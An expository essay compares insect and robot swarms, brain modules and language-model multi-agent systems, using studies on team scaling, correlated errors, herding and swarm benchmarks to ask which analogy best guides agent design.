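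This is good evidence for substrate independence, because 12 of the 16 members were real insects that could have ignored the machines. But it covers the units' behaviour in only one task, since the robots copied how a cockroach chooses a resting place, not how it feeds or breeds. The rule for resting could run on a chip, but the robots also needed the right chemicals for the cockroaches to accept them. They wore filter paper carrying the odour of male cockroaches, and tests with unmarked robots showed that this odour was important.

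In Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds*, Halloy explains that cockroaches suited the test better than ants or bees partly because their social structures are simpler. A robot that replaced a honeybee scout would have to dance and follow other bees' dances.

### A rule from bees under biased information

Engineers also use rules from animal groups in swarms made entirely of robots. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules that also appear in models of honeybees choosing a nest. A robot using direct switching copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour, while one using cross-inhibition has to become uncommitted before adopting a different opinion. Under both rules, robots advertise better options for longer.

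The researchers studied what happens when some information does not reflect the opinions of the rest of the swarm. They considered stubborn robots that broadcast one opinion and ignore others, attackers that alter messages, and robots that sometimes rely on their own sensors. Any of these can favour the better option or the worse one. For instance, the best site may also be the hardest to find.

On average, all three have the same effect on the equations, so two numbers can describe them. One is η, the share of updates that come from such a source, and the other is h, the share of those updates that favour the better option, A. With direct switching, the proportion a of robots that support A changes at the rate

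da/dt = (1 − η)ab(q₁ − q₂) + η[bh − a(1 − h)]

where b is the proportion that support B, and q₁ and q₂ are the qualities of A and B. Without outside influence, η is 0 and A eventually wins over the whole swarm, however slight its advantage. Now suppose that the qualities are 1 and 0.92 and that one update in ten comes from outside. If those updates favour A and B equally, support for A settles at 66%. If only 32% of them favour A, the swarm stays split in half.

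With the same values (η = 0.1 and h = 0.32), the equations for cross-inhibition lead to a clear majority, either 91% support for A or 96% support for B. A swarm that starts evenly divided tends towards B, the worse option.

Zakir and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations of 100 robots choosing between red and blue floor tiles. Cross-inhibition was usually faster, and its speed hardly changed as the swarm grew, whereas direct switching became slower. Direct switching was typically more accurate without outside influence, but even a little influence often left the swarm undecided. In some conditions, a moderate amount of influence made cross-inhibition more accurate because it kept the swarm from getting stuck on the worse option. With three or five options, direct switching was even less able to form a majority.

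These findings also bear on the theory of optimal choice. Direct switching brought the bee model closest to the theoretical optimum, but that result assumed ideal conditions. A swarm that is likely to have faulty members or misleading evidence may do better with a rule that is not optimal in theory.

The researchers ran 24 trials with 50 real robots, which move at a centimetre a second and can exchange messages over about ten centimetres. The results agreed with the simulations, but the trials tested only robots that sometimes relied on their own senses. The conclusions about stubborn robots and attackers come from the mathematical equivalence, which Zakir and colleagues warn may hide differences in small or spread-out swarms. The simplest equations predicted only the general pattern. To match the numbers, the researchers had to include the time robots spend measuring an option before they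 broadcast it. The rule taken from bees also worked in robots, but its exact results depended on how the robots carried it out.

The rule has been borrowed repeatedly over a long period, and the comparison with brains mattered most at the beginning, when it encouraged biologists to look for inhibition between bees. The robots use the bees' version, in which inhibition frees members for recruitment, so the design came mostly from comparing robots with bees. The comparison with computers contributed little, because although each robot runs a program, the rule would be just as useful if nothing in a bee resembled a program.

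### One language-model agent or several

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each action, such as searching the web or running code. Unlike insects and neurons, these agents can exchange pages of text in seconds, and engineers can copy them exactly. Both differences should help them cooperate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on these systems, distinguishes teams of a few complex agents from swarms of many simple ones.

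Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations. They gave both the same tools and the same total budget for reasoning, and arranged the teams in four ways. Agents in independent teams worked separately, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a lead agent that assigned and checked the work, while agents in decentralised teams debated. Hybrid teams had a lead agent, but the other agents also communicated directly to some extent. The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks.

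| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

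Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, and a lead agent can combine what they find. In the Minecraft tasks, however, the steps depend on one another. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took one step to look up and every agent could already see the inventory.

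Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. They consider this their most robust result, but it is hard to separate from the effect of dividing the work. Single agents were already better at the Minecraft tasks than at financial analysis, so either effect could explain why teams helped more with financial analysis. The threshold is only approximate, since decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on office work, where the single agent scored 63%. If the threshold holds for models newer than the 2025 ones tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, teams should help with fewer of these tasks as single agents improve.

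Each extra ant adds a brain to its colony, but these teams share a fixed budget, so each extra agent leaves less reasoning for the others. Teams also use much of the budget to coordinate. A single agent took about seven turns per task, and a hybrid team took about 44. Extrapolating from teams of up to four agents, Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would take about 157. A company willing to pay for more computing could avoid some of the losses, but not those caused by dividing work that has to be done in order.

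Studies from 2026 also find that adding agents eventually stops helping, but they measure different things. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accuracy in well-driven teams rose and then fell as agents were added, while the amount of text they processed roughly quadrupled each time the team doubled. On some tasks accuracy fell from the start, and one model's accuracy in logical reasoning dropped by 27% between one agent and eight. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight members. This measures text use, so a different team size might produce better software.

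### When copies agree too much

Copying an agent is cheap, but the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many independent agents a team is really worth. The title refers to a finding that Max Ringelmann published in 1913, that people pull less hard on a rope when they pull together. If the answers of any two agents have correlation r, a team of N is worth

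N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

independent agents. The formula follows from the one that Fokoué and colleagues applied to ants. When r is 0.85, thirty agents are worth only 1.2, and no number of further copies can raise this much.

In the main experiment, up to 30 copies of a small model answered questions alone and then twice revised their answers after reading everyone else's. On hard multiple-choice questions, their answers were about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents. The copies already agreed almost completely before the debate, so debate was not the main cause of this low variety. On mathematics problems with open answers, however, debate reduced the variety from about six independent answers to 1.8.

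The researchers also let agents revise their work after seeing only their own earlier answer, or answers to unrelated questions. In teams of identical models, these agents improved almost as much as those that debated. Most of the apparent benefit of debate therefore came from having another try.

Agreement does no harm when the shared answer is right, so variety alone is a poor measure of a team. But the copies were also right and wrong on largely the same questions, which limits what a majority vote can correct. Only mixing different models raised that limit in these tests, which mostly used models much smaller than the leading ones. Mixing can lower a team's score if some of the models are weaker. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model.

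Agents also influence one another's opinions. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents based on 13 models chose in turn among fixed options, which let the researchers see whether early choices misled later agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes a law that De Marzo, Castellano and García found for agents that can see their peers' opinions. An agent adopts opinion A with probability

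P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the lead of A over B as a share of the group, and β is the strength of the pull towards the majority. If 60% of a group supports A, m is 0.2. With β = 1.5, each agent then adopts A with a probability of 65%, so the lead grows. With β = 0.8, the probability is only 58%, so the lead shrinks. A group can reach consensus only if β is above 1.

The pull weakens as groups grow, and *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) also reports this pattern. For one older model, Llama 3 70B, β fell to 1 at about 50 agents, while more capable models could still agree in groups of 1,000. Near this tipping point, the group follows the same equation as a bee swarm close to a decision, but here too the symmetry between the two options is enough to explain the match.

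### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of only about 1.2. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification on its own did not predict success.

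The ranking still makes sense because a lead agent can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, while the program in an independent team copies it in unchecked. Independent agents might do better if the program took a vote, as long as their mistakes were not too similar.

A lead agent can also spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) modelled errors much as epidemiologists model infections, and found that they spread quickly through teams with many connections or a central hub, and more slowly through decentralised ones. This need not contradict the advantage of centralised teams, because a hub that checks what it receives differs from one that merely passes it on. Engineers can learn little about such checking from neurons or ants, which cannot read one another's reasoning and point out flaws.

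### Language models with only a local view

Some researchers have tested language models under the restrictions that insects face. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SwarmBench, a set of five tasks such as hunting, foraging and moving in formation. Each agent saw only a five-by-five patch of a grid and could send short anonymous messages to its neighbours. The 13 models had no special training for the tasks. They crowded into traffic jams, formed small groups that shared nothing with the rest, and lost track of the nest's location. Only two models managed to push a large, awkwardly shaped object out of the way.

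Larger groups were better at moving a simpler object but worse at foraging, where agents got in one another's way. Messages strongly influenced what agents did next, but their content was only weakly related to the group's success. These results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what language models can do, though agents still have trouble using messages well.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) gave each agent a separate piece of the data needed to solve a problem. In 1,620 experiments, agents exchanged information readily but often failed to combine what they had received. On complex problems, groups did worse when a leader emerged spontaneously, because the leader became a bottleneck.

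In September 2026, Zou, Zhu and colleagues tried a swarm-based solution in *Waggle*. They trained a language model to follow one rule that every agent shares. The agents have no names, roles or manager. At each step, an agent considers its own evidence and its neighbours' recent messages, then chooses an action, a short message and whether to make or withdraw a commitment. Messages expire, much as pheromone evaporates. The table gives success rates on Silo-Bench, including those of agents that followed a swarm rule written by hand.

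| Number of agents | No messages | Hand-written rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11% | 78% | 86% |
| 32 | 10% | 70% | 79% |
| 64 | 12% | 15% | 58% |

Without further training, the learned rule still succeeded about 48% of the time with 128 agents. It also worked well when late evidence contradicted the group's choice. When the researchers prevented agents from withdrawing their commitments, the groups could no longer recover. In bee swarms, stop signals play a similar role to these withdrawals.

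Tests on SwarmBench show that more communication is not always better. When 64 agents hunted prey, groups without messages scored 7.0, groups with ordinary messages 1.0, and groups with the learned rule 8.2. But when agents had to synchronise their signals, groups without messages scored zero.

The success was due partly to the language model and partly to the engineers, who fixed in advance how messages travel, when they expire and which ones are valid. The rule succeeded on only 17% of the hardest Silo-Bench problems with 64 agents. The benchmarks also limited every agent to a local view, which an engineer would not normally do if one agent could read all the data.

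### Brain, swarm or firm

Other researchers recommend learning from human organisations. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues that the growth of firms can guide the growth of agent teams. A manager deciding whether to hire asks what one more person would add and how much work it would take to coordinate them, and an engineer can ask the same about an agent. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) extends the idea to institutions for populations of AI research agents.

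For small teams, the firm seems the best of the three models. An engineer using it would expect gains when work divides easily, growing coordination overhead, and benefits from checking, and Kim and colleagues observed all three. The model is less helpful when agents are copies of one another, because a firm does not normally hire 30 people with identical knowledge and habits.

The swarm is a better model for many agents that each see only part of a problem. On Silo-Bench with 64 agents, Zou and colleagues' shared rule succeeded 58% of the time, while methods that designed an explicit organisation for the team succeeded at most 22% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly even, because those methods kept their own ways of passing information, but the difference is large.

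The case for using the brain as a model mostly concerns the internal design of a single AI system. In *The Generalist Brain Module*, Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025) propose building neural networks from many copies of one small module. They draw on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who suggested in the 1970s that the cortex consists of small columns of neurons with the same basic design. Jeff Hawkins later proposed that each column learns its own models of objects and that the columns vote on what the animal is perceiving.

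Kvalsund and Lepperød then reverse the usual comparison and treat the cortex as a swarm. Their definition of a swarm requires many similar individuals, simple local interactions and self-organised group behaviour. Cortical columns arguably meet this definition, but it does not require individuals to move. Columns keep their places and connections, so the cortex remains a solid brain. Kvalsund and Lepperød acknowledge that critics doubt whether columns are as alike as the theory needs, or whether the column has any function as a unit.

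The comparison has still suggested designs that work. Researchers have trained copies of one module to control different parts of a robot's body, and some of these controllers could move the robot after it lost a limb, or could control bodies they had not trained on. Nine modules with nine adjustable numbers each would normally have 81 numbers to learn, but identical modules share the same nine.

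Identical modules also have a weakness, which Kvalsund and Lepperød call the symmetry dilemma. If two of them receive the same input and do not act at random, they produce the same output, and one is redundant. Zou and colleagues proved a related result, that their agents cannot single out a leader if nothing distinguishes their positions. In the cortex, each column in a sensory area receives signals from a different patch of the body. Engineers can similarly give each copy of a language model different documents to read, and could use Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula to measure how much independence this adds.
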